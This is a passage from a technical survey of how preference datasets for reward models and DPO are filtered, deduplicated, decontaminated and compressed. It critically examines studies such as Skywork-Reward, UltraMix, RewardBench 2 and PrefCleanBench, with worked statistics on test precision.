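Difference vectors are hard to interpret, so a developer may prefer to keep a balance of recognisable tasks. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the intentions behind each prompt in a collection of instruction-tuning datasets. ChatGPT made up its own tags and produced over 100,000 different ones. The team dropped those that appeared fewer than 20 times, then merged variants in spelling and meaning, which left about 6,600. They measured a dataset's diversity by the share of these tags it contains, and its complexity by the average number of tags per prompt.

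The selection algorithm sorts the prompts by number of tags and works down the list, keeping each prompt that adds a tag not yet seen. When it reaches the end, it clears its record of tags and repeats the process until it has enough prompts. It covered every tag with 6,000 of about 306,000 samples, while a random 6,000 covered about 72%. Model quality generally rose with coverage, but changed little between 50% and 90%.

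Tags describe only the prompt, so two pairs about the same coding request get the same tags even if one shows a preference for correct code and the other a preference for helpful comments. A developer who wants to cover both tasks and preferences also needs difference vectors, or something like them.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that filtering for quality can accidentally leave few examples of some tasks. They combined five DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and TuluDPO, the largest, with about 273,000 pairs. A language model rated each prompt's quality and difficulty and assigned it to a task category, and a reward model scored both responses. They kept a pair if the prompt was good or excellent and not very easy, and if the chosen response outscored the rejected one. The chosen response's score also had to be above the 25th percentile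 for its dataset, or the 80th for a code dataset. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained.

| Training pairs | Information seeking | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average benchmark score, Llama 3.1 8B | Average benchmark score, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 48.6% | 19.0% | 5.3% | 12.7% | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| 170,000 after filtering | 28.5% | 5.8% | 24.8% | 17.3% | 54.2 | 60.5 |
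| 187,000 after the first addition | 33.4% | 7.9% | 22.1% | 14.5% | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| 190,000 after the second addition | 38.7% | 9.2% | 19.6% | 12.9% | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The score threshold may explain some of the thinning. Reward models learn only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts may not be comparable. If reasoning prompts tend to get lower scores, a single threshold removes more of them, however good the pairs are. A separate threshold for each task would avoid this.

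To repair the mixture, Djuhera and colleagues first added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model. They then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, accepting prompts of average quality if the chosen response scored above the 70th percentile. The result, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Across eight models, its average score on 14 benchmarks was 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than TuluDPO's. Before these additions, the mixture had done worse than TuluDPO for two of the eight models, and worse on coding and instruction-following for both models in the table.

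The reported task shares don't match these additions. Adding 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs should have raised the combined share of those tasks, but the table shows it falling. The last 3,000 pairs could have raised the information-seeking share from 33.4% to at most 34.5%, but the reported share is 38.7%. The paper gives a different breakdown of TuluDPO elsewhere, with 38% information seeking and 17% mathematics. The later mixtures trained better models, but restoring the thinned tasks may or may not be the reason. UltraMix also draws on sources that TuluDPO lacks, and the main comparison doesn't include a random sample of 190,000 pairs from the same five datasets.

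### A rare danger or an outlier

Some Egida pairs concern a jailbreak that disguises a request as Python code in need of improvement. Zhang and colleagues give an example whose difference vector has a component of 104 along a direction specific to Egida. They also give an Anthropic-HH pair in which a user asks why Chinese cars are bad. In the chosen response the assistant claims to know nothing about Hondas, and in the rejected one it asks whether the user means that Hondas are bad. This pair has a component of 117 along a direction specific to Anthropic-HH. It looks at least as valuable as the jailbreak pair if judged only by the size of the component, although it teaches very little about safety.

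A rule that favours pairs far from the others will pick up both noise and pairs that show rare dangers, and the usual protections against noise suppress both. DOG-DPO multiplies each squared dataset-specific component by $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the pair's distance from the dataset's average, adjusted for how much the data normally vary. With ten dataset-specific directions, the average $d^2$ is 10, and a pair at that distance gets a weight of about 0.007. A pair twice as far from the average gets about two billionths, whether it is garbled or shows a rare attack.

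Principal component analysis can discard a rare direction even earlier. Suppose 20 pairs out of 10,000 have a component of 5 along some direction and the rest have none. The variance along that direction is only about 0.05, so the direction won't be among the top 50 components if those have variances of 1 or more. Analysing each dataset separately helps keep Egida's attacks, which are common within Egida but rare in the pool, but it wouldn't help keep an attack that is rare in all five datasets.

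InsTag discards any tag that appears fewer than 20 times, so a real task with 19 prompts is lost along with the meaningless tags. It also applies this minimum before merging variants of the same tag. Three spellings that appear 15 times each are therefore all discarded, even though they total 45 appearances. Merging the variants first would save some rare tasks.

The design of Han and colleagues protects rare directions better, because the best share of labels for a direction is proportional to the square root of its entry in $I$. If a direction matters for one prompt in 10,000 and is otherwise like the rest, it should get about 1% as many labels as a direction that matters for every prompt, rather than 0.01%. But the matrix measures only how often and how much responses vary, so the design gives no extra weight to dangerous mistakes over clumsy sentences.

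Outliers do less damage when they can serve only as rejected responses. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) generates many responses to a prompt, groups them by embedding and trains the model against the lowest-rated response in each group. A garbled response in a group of its own is a bad answer, so training against it is reasonable. The drawback is that when a group contains only good answers, the model is still trained against one of them.

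Repetition is better evidence of a real pattern than distance is. If 20 difference vectors of length 1 all point the same way, their average also has length 1, but if they point in random directions, its length is about 0.22. A consistent group could still come from a repeated fault, such as responses cut off mid-sentence, so someone should read the pairs, which takes only minutes for a group of 20. For dangers a developer already knows about, the safest course is to set the relevant pairs aside before running the diversity rule.

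The developer should also keep several pairs for each rare direction. If 10% of labels are wrong, keeping a single pair leaves a 10% chance that the model learns the direction backwards. With five pairs, the chance that most of their labels are wrong is below 1%. However, a diversity rule would tend to discard four of the five as redundant.

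## Removing examples from evaluation sets

Removing pairs from a test set changes only the model's score, so a pair that is useless for training may still be worth keeping in the test set.

Developers remove test items to eliminate *contamination* (overlap between the test and the model's training data), to drop items that are faulty or repeat others, and to make the test cheaper to run while still ranking models in the same order. These purposes can conflict. For example, an item that every model gets right doesn't help rank them, but it may be a good item, and deleting it lowers every model's accuracy.

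### The Skywork overlap

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 80,000 of 378,000 public preference pairs and trained two reward models on them. One of the models ranked first on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test prompts.

The suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset written entirely by a large Llama model. Given only the text that normally precedes a user's message, the model wrote a user message and then answered it. The maintainers suspect that Llama had trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them, which would mean the Skywork team contaminated their data without using the test set themselves.

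They removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which left about 77,000, and retrained both models. The RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the Llama-based model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger Gemma-based one. The paper reports gains in every category except Chat, but its table shows the Gemma model falling from 91.4 to 89.9 on Chat Hard.

The cleaning cut the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. Many of the deleted prompts must have matched the same few test prompts. When the team removed the remaining matches, the scores hardly changed.

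### What the higher scores leave open

Contamination should inflate a score, so removing it should lower the score. The scores rose instead, so Liu and colleagues question whether the overlap was real contamination. They suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflict with RewardBench's.

If that explanation is right, removing the pairs had two effects. Suppose familiarity with the test prompts had been adding 0.4 points to the Llama model's score, while the conflicting preferences had been subtracting 1.0. Removing the pairs would then raise the score by 0.6, as observed, even though contamination had inflated the original score. A fairer test would remove the same number of Magpie Ultra pairs that don't match RewardBench and compare the results. The team could also have checked whether accuracy on the test prompts that lost their matches fell relative to accuracy on the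 others.

The gains are also small. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. And the team used a validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, whereas their description of the original training mentions only a fixed two passes through the data.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. For their later work on Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues tested the original and retrained models on seven benchmarks:

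| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, cleaned | Gemma 27B, original | Gemma 27B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | Harder questions in six domains | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| PPE Preference | Human votes | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers that a program can check | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
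| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | Resistance to misleading style | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on hard problems | 62.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Average | | 70.1 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 |

The cleaned Llama model gained 0.6 points on RewardBench and lost 7.1 on RM-Bench. Removing the pairs evidently did more than reduce the models' exposure to RewardBench, so the RewardBench scores alone can't show how much the overlap mattered.

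### A smaller overlap, and a different leak

RewardBench's maintainers also contacted Wang and colleagues, the Nvidia team behind HelpSteer2-Preference, about 42 overlapping prompts. The team retrained their reward model without those prompts, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could chance, since the difference is smaller than one standard error. The 42 prompts make up 1.4% of RewardBench, so the overlap could have raised the score by at most about 1.4 points.

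The team also point out that the responses to the shared prompts came from different models, so the reward model couldn't have memorised the right answers. The same is probably true of most of the Skywork overlap. A dataset that also contained the test's responses and labels would be a much more serious problem.

Scores can also be too high without any shared text, and deleting overlapping prompts doesn't correct this. Wang and colleagues saved several checkpoints of each model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which favours checkpoints that got lucky on that test. After the Skywork team refined their data further, their Gemma model reached 96.8 on RewardBench, but they held it back, partly because they couldn't tell whether it had improved or had only fitted the benchmark more closely.

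### Finding overlap with n-grams

Developers usually look for contamination with n-grams, runs of consecutive words that also help find near-duplicates within a training set. Shorter runs catch more real overlaps but produce more false matches. Each of the 42 HelpSteer2 prompts shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. "I want you to act as a" is seven words long, so a request to act as a novelist would match a request to act as a travel guide. Wang and colleagues found that many of the 42 matches were of this kind.

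For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared training pairs with the opening prompts of benchmark items. Even when they required a match of 13 consecutive words, they got the 23% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier.

That figure doesn't measure how much contamination the filter missed. A prompt of 12 words or fewer, such as RewardBench 2's request to name a colour of the rainbow, contains no 13-word run, so a strict 13-word rule would miss even an exact copy. To look for missed cases, the team searched again with runs of 5 to 13 words, this time including the responses, and had a language model examine the matches. They found no further contamination. This search would catch most short copies but could still miss a thorough paraphrase.

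False alarms do little harm in a training set of millions of pairs, so a loose filter is reasonable there. They matter more when a developer uses the filter to delete test items. If role-play prompts often start with the same seven words, the filter could remove most of the role-play items from the test.

### Deleting the overlap from the test

Developers can remove overlapping pairs from the test set instead of the training data, which avoids retraining but makes the new score hard to compare with scores on the full test. Removing them from the training data keeps the test the same for every model but requires retraining. A fair comparison of two models trained on different data has to use only the test items that neither training set contains.

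Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, cleaned their evaluation data in this way. They had set aside 24,806 pairs to confirm their findings about ways of training reward models. They converted every prompt to lower case, standardised its characters and spacing, and dropped each pair whose prompt also appeared in their training, validation or ordinary test data. This removed 2,245 pairs. Only 121 of these overlapped with the training data, while 904 overlapped with the validation data and 1,252 with the test data. (A few overlapped with more than one.)

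Overlap with a validation set is worth removing because researchers often use that set to choose between models, which can make the final result look better than it should. The remaining 22,561 pairs share only 12,554 prompts, so they are not all separate pieces of evidence.

### Filtering out faulty items

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70% of the final prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that existing reward models trained on them. The team also checked for overlap with twenty language model tests. They wanted to show that a reward model's score predicts its performance on such tests, and shared prompts could have exaggerated that link.

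The way the team verified the responses depended on the domain:

| Domain | Items | How the team checked the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether each response was accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tested whether the response followed the instruction |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item |
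| Safety | 450 | A language model with a scoring guide, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | A manual check of the method, but not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check |

The Focus items need less checking because the team altered each prompt slightly and had a model answer the altered version, so its response is off-topic for the original prompt. The Ties items have several equally good answers, as when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. To do well on them, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

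These checks make the labels more reliable, but they can make the test less typical of real use. The Factuality rule excludes any response on which the two judges disagree. Those responses probably include many of the subtle errors that are hardest for reward models to detect, so a score on the remaining items mainly measures performance on clearer cases.

### What a shorter test costs in precision

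If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent items, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 3,000 items and 2.3 points with 300. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice as large, so the 300-item test can't distinguish 80% accuracy from 77% or 83%.

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than comparing them on different items, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ items and their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$. With $d = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.04$, it is about 0.6 percentage points for 3,000 items and 1.8 for 300, so a four-point lead is clear with 3,000 items but only just detectable with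 300.

An average over categories of different sizes is less precise than one would expect from the total number of items. RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight, so one Ties item counts almost five times as much as one Focus item. If a model scored 80% in every domain, and Ties were scored as ordinary accuracy, the standard error of the average would be about 1.1 points. A test that weighted every item equally would reach the same precision with about 1,300 items.

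Repeated items make the error look smaller than it is. Suppose a test of 3,000 items contains 300 distinct ones, each copied ten times. The formula gives 0.7 points for $n = 3{,}000$, but a model that gets one copy right gets all ten right, so the real standard error is still 2.3 points. More generally, if items come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have a correlation of $r$, the variance grows by a factor of

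$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Lin and colleagues kept 22,561 pairs. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.27 points if all the pairs were independent, but about 0.36 points if a model always got the same result on every pair with the same prompt. The team avoided the problem of correlated results by averaging the results for each prompt and then weighting every prompt equally.

Deleting the repeats is another solution, but not always the right one. If many users ask the same question, a test of everyday performance should count that question more than once. A developer can keep the repeats and still calculate the error from the number of distinct prompts.

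### Testing where reward models disagree

Two good reward models agree on most pairs, so most labels in a random test set help little in telling which model is better. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for the pairs on which two models differ most and have a judge label only those.

They took 1,000 prompts from public benchmarks, having first rewritten the pool's prompts to reduce contamination, and collected five responses to each. Ten reward models scored every response. The team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then searched for the prompts and responses with the largest value of

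$$\Big|\big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' rescaled scores. If model A gives the responses 0.9 and 0.2 while model B gives them 0.3 and 0.8, the value is $|0.7 - (-0.5)| = 1.2$. Ten models form 45 match-ups, and the team kept the top ten pairs from each, so the judge (Claude Sonnet 4) had to label 450 pairs instead of 10,000. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. Finally, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the wins and losses to rank the reward models.

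The ranking was stable across five runs with different prompts and responses, much more so than when pairs were chosen at random. But it was very different from RewardBench 2's ranking. The original Gemma-based Skywork model, trained before the decontamination, came first and agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its selected pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama model came last with 24.9%, although its RewardBench 2 score of 84.1 is the highest in Malik and colleagues' table.

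When two models choose opposite responses, one of them must disagree with the judge. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, as expected if nearly all the selected pairs produced such opposite choices. The average would stay near 50% even if every model became much more accurate. A rate of 24.9%, although lower than guessing would give, therefore doesn't mean that the model usually prefers the wrong response.

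The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If a model gives one terrible response a score of −30 and all the others scores between 0 and 10, rescaling puts the others between 0.75 and 1. That model's margins will then nearly always be small, so the pairs selected will largely depend on its opponent's most confident choices, which are the ones the opponent is most likely to get right. Luo and colleagues don't report how much the ranking would change with a different scaling.

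### Shortening a test without changing the ranking

Benchmark compression uses the results of many models on a full test to find a small subset that ranks the models in nearly the same order. Most of the evidence comes from language models that answer questions, and some from models that also process images. None of it shows that the same methods work for reward models.

In *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), Ok, Kang and Lee compressed 43 benchmarks for models that process images and text. They first deleted items that all 30 of their models got right and items that most models could answer without seeing the image. They kept items that every model got wrong, since later models may solve them. For each type of task, they then relied mainly on the benchmark whose scores best matched the average for that type.

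Within benchmarks, they favoured items on which the models' results varied most. If a share $q$ of models gets an item right, the variance is $q(1-q)$, which is highest when half the models do. They also grouped similar items and kept one from each group, because the subset could otherwise fill up with near-copies of one informative item. Finally, they kept five of the 18 task types. The resulting test has less than 3% of the original items and largely preserves the ranking.

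Compression is designed to preserve the ranking of models, but it can change their scores a great deal. Suppose every model gets the same 400 of 1,000 items right. Deleting those items lowers an accuracy of 80% to 67% and one of 70% to 50%. The order stays the same, but the gap grows from 10 points to 17. The shorter test also can't detect a future model that fails some of the deleted items.

Even the ranking may change where it matters most. Ok and colleagues measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

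$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the change in model $i$'s rank. If the best two of 30 models swap places, $\rho$ is still 0.9996. A developer who wants to choose the best model could therefore pick the wrong one from a test with an almost perfect correlation.

Evaluation sets for reward models could be harder to shrink. Most leading reward models in 2025 shared a base model or training data, so the variation across a large group of them may reflect only a few independent sets of preferences. Examples chosen using that variation might not distinguish between models built differently.

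### Why a selected test gives a different accuracy

Suppose two reward models take a test of 10,000 pairs. Both are right on 8,500 and both are wrong on 500. Model A alone is right on 700, and model B alone on 300, so their accuracies are 92% and 88%. Keeping only the 1,000 pairs where they disagree changes their scores to 70% and 30%. Model A still ranks higher, but neither score is close to the model's accuracy on the original test.

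A developer can recover the original accuracy by also labelling a random sample of the other pairs. Finding the disagreements requires no labels, only the two models' choices. Suppose the developer labels all 1,000 disagreements and a random 450 of the 9,000 agreements, of which about 425 turn out to be correct. Each sampled agreement stands for 20, so the estimate for model A is

$$\frac{700 + 20 \times 425}{10{,}000} = 92\%$$

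Weighting the selected pairs works because every pair had a known chance of selection. It doesn't work when a method keeps only the pairs with the largest disagreements, because the other pairs had no chance of selection and weighting the kept pairs can't account for them.

Keeping only the pairs that don't follow from others causes a similar problem. Suppose the correct ranking of four responses is A, B, C, D. The three pairs of neighbours imply the other three pairs, so a test might keep only those three neighbouring pairs. One reward model ranks the responses B, A, C, D, and another ranks them D, A, B, C. Each gets two of the three neighbouring pairs right and scores 67%. On all six pairs, the first model scores 83% and the second only 50%, because it puts the worst response first.

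A model that gets all the neighbouring pairs right must also get the deleted pairs right, because the neighbouring pairs imply them. This is why the minimal test in *Value Alignment Verification* can certify an agent that passes. Once a model gets a neighbouring pair wrong, its results on the neighbouring pairs no longer determine its results on the deleted ones.

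## What pruning does to measured model quality

Researchers have often trained better models on part of a preference dataset than on all of it. The argument that less data gives better models has four premises:

- Some pairs make the trained model worse.
- The pruning score finds those pairs.
- The remaining pairs still contain what the model needs.
- The metric measures the quality that the developer cares about.

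Good evidence supports the premise that some pairs do harm. Deng and colleagues found that models trained on the pairs with the most negative margins did far worse than models trained on random pairs. Those pairs were extreme cases, though, and a few of them in a large dataset may make little difference.

Pruning can also improve a model by shortening training. If training makes one pass through the data, removing 30% of the pairs also removes 30% of the updates. When training on the full dataset pushes a model too far from its reference model, stopping sooner improves it, and a random subset of the same size would work as well as a carefully chosen one.

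### Thirteen cleaning methods

The broadest test of the argument is PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li's benchmark for comparing cleaning methods. They applied 13 methods to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version with DPO, and compared the resulting models with the same model trained on the original data.

Eight of the methods come from four label filters: a GPT-4o judge, the reward gap, and the majority and unanimous votes of six reward models. Each filter either removes the flagged pairs or flips their labels. Two more methods use InsTag's tags to keep 6,000 prompts, either the most complex or the most varied. The last three use *instruction-following difficulty*:

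$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

Perplexity is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. The ratio used here is a response's perplexity after the prompt divided by its perplexity on its own, so a response whose perplexity falls from 20 to 10 when the prompt is added has a ratio of 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the prompt makes the response harder to predict, which suggests the two don't belong together. One method removes pairs whose chosen response has a ratio above 1, along with those whose ratios are lowest. The other two subtract the rejected response's ratio from the chosen one's, then remove or flip the pairs with the smallest differences.

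The table gives the average reward of each model's answers, from a reward model outside the voting committee. Brackets show the win-tie rate against the model trained on uncleaned data.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 (49.0%) | 4.189 (67.5%) | 6.928 (73.0%) | 5.657 (47.0%) |
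| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 (57.0%) | 3.991 (58.5%) | 5.745 (62.5%) | 5.300 (51.5%) |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 (68.0%) | 3.889 (68.0%) | 6.482 (66.5%) | 6.534 (63.5%) |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 (52.0%) | 4.114 (69.0%) | 6.125 (64.5%) | 5.207 (46.5%) |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 (61.5%) | 4.050 (63.0%) | 3.273 (52.5%) | 5.211 (52.0%) |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 (62.5%) | 4.020 (63.0%) | 3.201 (55.5%) | 5.371 (42.0%) |
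| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 (70.5%) | 4.253 (65.0%) | 8.478 (77.0%) | 6.834 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 (69.5%) | 4.028 (63.5%) | 3.179 (55.0%) | 5.458 (49.5%) |
| Most complex prompts | 6.720 (76.0%) | 4.001 (63.5%) | 7.034 (78.0%) | 6.518 (55.0%) |
| Most varied prompts | 6.770 (69.5%) | 3.905 (63.5%) | 7.174 (71.0%) | 6.682 (62.5%) |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.972 (38.5%) | 3.843 (58.0%) | 6.244 (67.5%) | 5.826 (53.0%) |
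| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.817 (73.0%) | 3.992 (69.0%) | 7.105 (77.0%) | 6.750 (65.0%) |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.327 (56.5%) | 4.065 (65.0%) | 5.228 (66.0%) | 5.496 (47.5%) |

Majority-vote removal raised the average reward on Anthropic-HH from 6.001 to 7.287 and was the only method to raise average reward on all four datasets. Only 22 of the 52 models trained on cleaned data had a higher average reward than the model trained on uncleaned data. On UltraFeedback, only three of 13 did, one of them by just 0.005.

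Removing the flagged pairs gave a higher average reward than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons, and a higher win-tie rate in 14. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping the label can't fix a poor prompt. The filter evidently finds pairs worth removing, but often for reasons other than the wrong labels it was designed to detect.

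They argue that the majority vote works better than a single GPT-4o judge because it handles pairs of harmful responses differently. In their account, the judge picks one response more or less at random and so keeps half of these pairs, whereas six models give mixed votes and are more likely to remove them. But if six models vote at random, at least four reject the label only 34% of the time, so the majority rule would keep more of these pairs than the judge does. A simpler explanation is that the reward models are more accurate. The six scored between 90.4 and 95.1 on RewardBench, while *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a small judge model, gives GPT-4o a score of 84.6.

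Data quality doesn't easily explain the PKU-SafeRLHF results. Unanimous-vote removal, which deletes the pairs that all six models rejected, cut the average reward to 3.273, about half the uncleaned score. Majority-vote removal deletes all of those pairs and more, yet it raised the score to 8.478. Two other reward models also rated the unanimous-vote model well below the uncleaned one, so the drop isn't specific to one reward model. It may come from chance differences between training runs, which Yeh and Li don't measure, since their error analysis compares reward models rather than training seeds.

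### Other training methods and base models

Yeh and Li tested majority-vote removal with DPO and seven other preference-training methods on the four datasets, and it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations. When they used DPO on five base models, it raised the average reward in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Those 15 gains included all ten results on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but only five of the ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

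Keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts also raised the average reward in 25 of the 32 combinations of dataset and training method. This rule uses only the prompts, and on Anthropic-HH it keeps less than 4% of the 160,800 training pairs. At 64 pairs per update, one pass takes 94 DPO updates instead of about 2,500. Complex prompts may be better training material, or Llama 3 8B may do better with much less training. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include a random subset.

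The complexity rule did less well with the other four base models. It raised the average reward in seven of 16 cases, compared with 11 for majority-vote removal. This makes it more likely that the vote adds something beyond shorter training, though it is less clear what. Correcting mistakes may not be the main benefit, because the gains were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of the labels. The gains may instead arise because the six voting models and the model that scores the answers share preferences that the dataset's annotators did not have.

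Cleaning also took longer than training. The six scoring passes over Anthropic-HH took up to six hours on four H200 GPUs, while the two training stages together took at most three and a half. A developer who trains only once on the cleaned data would therefore save no compute, though model quality might improve.

### Removing 10 to 40%

For two of the removal methods, Yeh and Li varied the share of pairs they removed. These are the average rewards:

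| Dataset | Removal method | None removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | Reward gap | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
| Anthropic-HH | Difficulty gap | 6.001 | 6.060 | 5.784 | 5.817 | 5.798 |
| UltraFeedback | Reward gap | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| UltraFeedback | Difficulty gap | 4.109 | 4.165 | 3.719 | 3.708 | 3.992 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward gap | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
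| PKU-SafeRLHF | Difficulty gap | 6.318 | 7.105 | 6.322 | 6.929 | 6.719 |
| HelpSteer2 | Reward gap | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difficulty gap | 6.509 | 5.814 | 6.561 | 6.750 | 6.705 |

On UltraFeedback, removing pairs by reward gap lowered the average reward at every removal level, and removing more pairs lowered it further. Either the removed pairs were useful or the dataset had few harmful ones.

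Yeh and Li conclude that the best removal rate is between 20% and 30%. The win-tie rates support this in five of the eight rows, but the average rewards support it in only three and are highest at 10% removal in four. In most rows, the scores also rise and fall repeatedly as the removal rate increases. Real effects of the removal rate would probably change more smoothly, so these jumps suggest that chance moves the scores by several tenths of a point, which is more than the 0.144 gain from majority-vote removal on UltraFeedback.

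### What a win-tie rate can show

Each win-tie rate comes from 200 randomly chosen test prompts. At 65%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is nearly seven points. The 13 rates on UltraFeedback average 64.3% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the spread that chance alone would produce if all 13 models were equally good.

They could also all be exactly as good as the uncleaned model if 29% of the comparisons ended in ties. Wins minus losses would be a clearer measure, since equal models score zero no matter how often they tie.

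Win-tie rate and average reward often moved in opposite directions. In 24 of the 52 results with Llama 3 8B and DPO, the win-tie rate was above 50% but the average reward was lower than without cleaning. The largest conflict was with CPO, another preference-training method. After majority-vote removal on HelpSteer2, the model had a win-tie rate of 70.5%, but its average reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. A few bad answers could lower the average this much without losing many comparisons, but only if their rewards were very low.

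For methods with an adjustable removal rate, Yeh and Li report the best result from four rates. If all four were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the highest would add about one standard error, or 3.4 points, to the win-tie rate. The criterion for "best" also varies. In seven of the eight rows above, the removal rate used in the main comparison has the highest win-tie rate, but for reward-gap removal on PKU-SafeRLHF, it has the highest average reward instead.

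The judges aren't fully independent of the filters either. GPT-4o judges the answers with the same prompt it uses to clean the data, although the GPT-4o filter still did poorly on Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2. The average reward may favour the majority-vote filter, since leading reward models often share base models or training data. When Yeh and Li rescored the answers with two more reward models, majority-vote removal came first in six of eight comparisons. But one of the two reward models scored the model trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback above all 13 trained on cleaned versions.

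Human and GPT-4o judgments showed high agreement on a sample of 50 Anthropic-HH prompts. This supports GPT-4o's verdicts on that dataset, but it doesn't make estimates from 200 prompts more precise.

### Random selection in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares an active method for choosing which pairs to label with random selection, a control that PrefCleanBench lacks. It studies online DPO, in which the model in training keeps writing new responses and a judge labels some of them. The active method first picks the prompts whose responses the model finds least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. Both methods used the same number of labels and updates, and each result is an average over three seeds.

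They measured two things: the win rate against the model before preference training, as decided by the judge that had supplied the labels, and the average change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to GPT-5. Five of the 27 combinations show how varied the results were:

| Model, task and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
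|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and active selection had the better accuracy change in 16. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. If people supplied the labels, three extra minutes of GPU time per batch could cost little compared with their wages, but active selection didn't reliably produce better models from the same number of labels.

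Active selection's clearest benefit was fewer collapses when training Gemma 2B for harmlessness. With the Beaver judge, random selection lost an average of 9.55 points across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.90, which would fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed. Active selection avoided such failures there, but across all 27 combinations it still had three average losses of more than nine points, compared with six for random selection. One of the three was for the same Gemma model on UltraFeedback.

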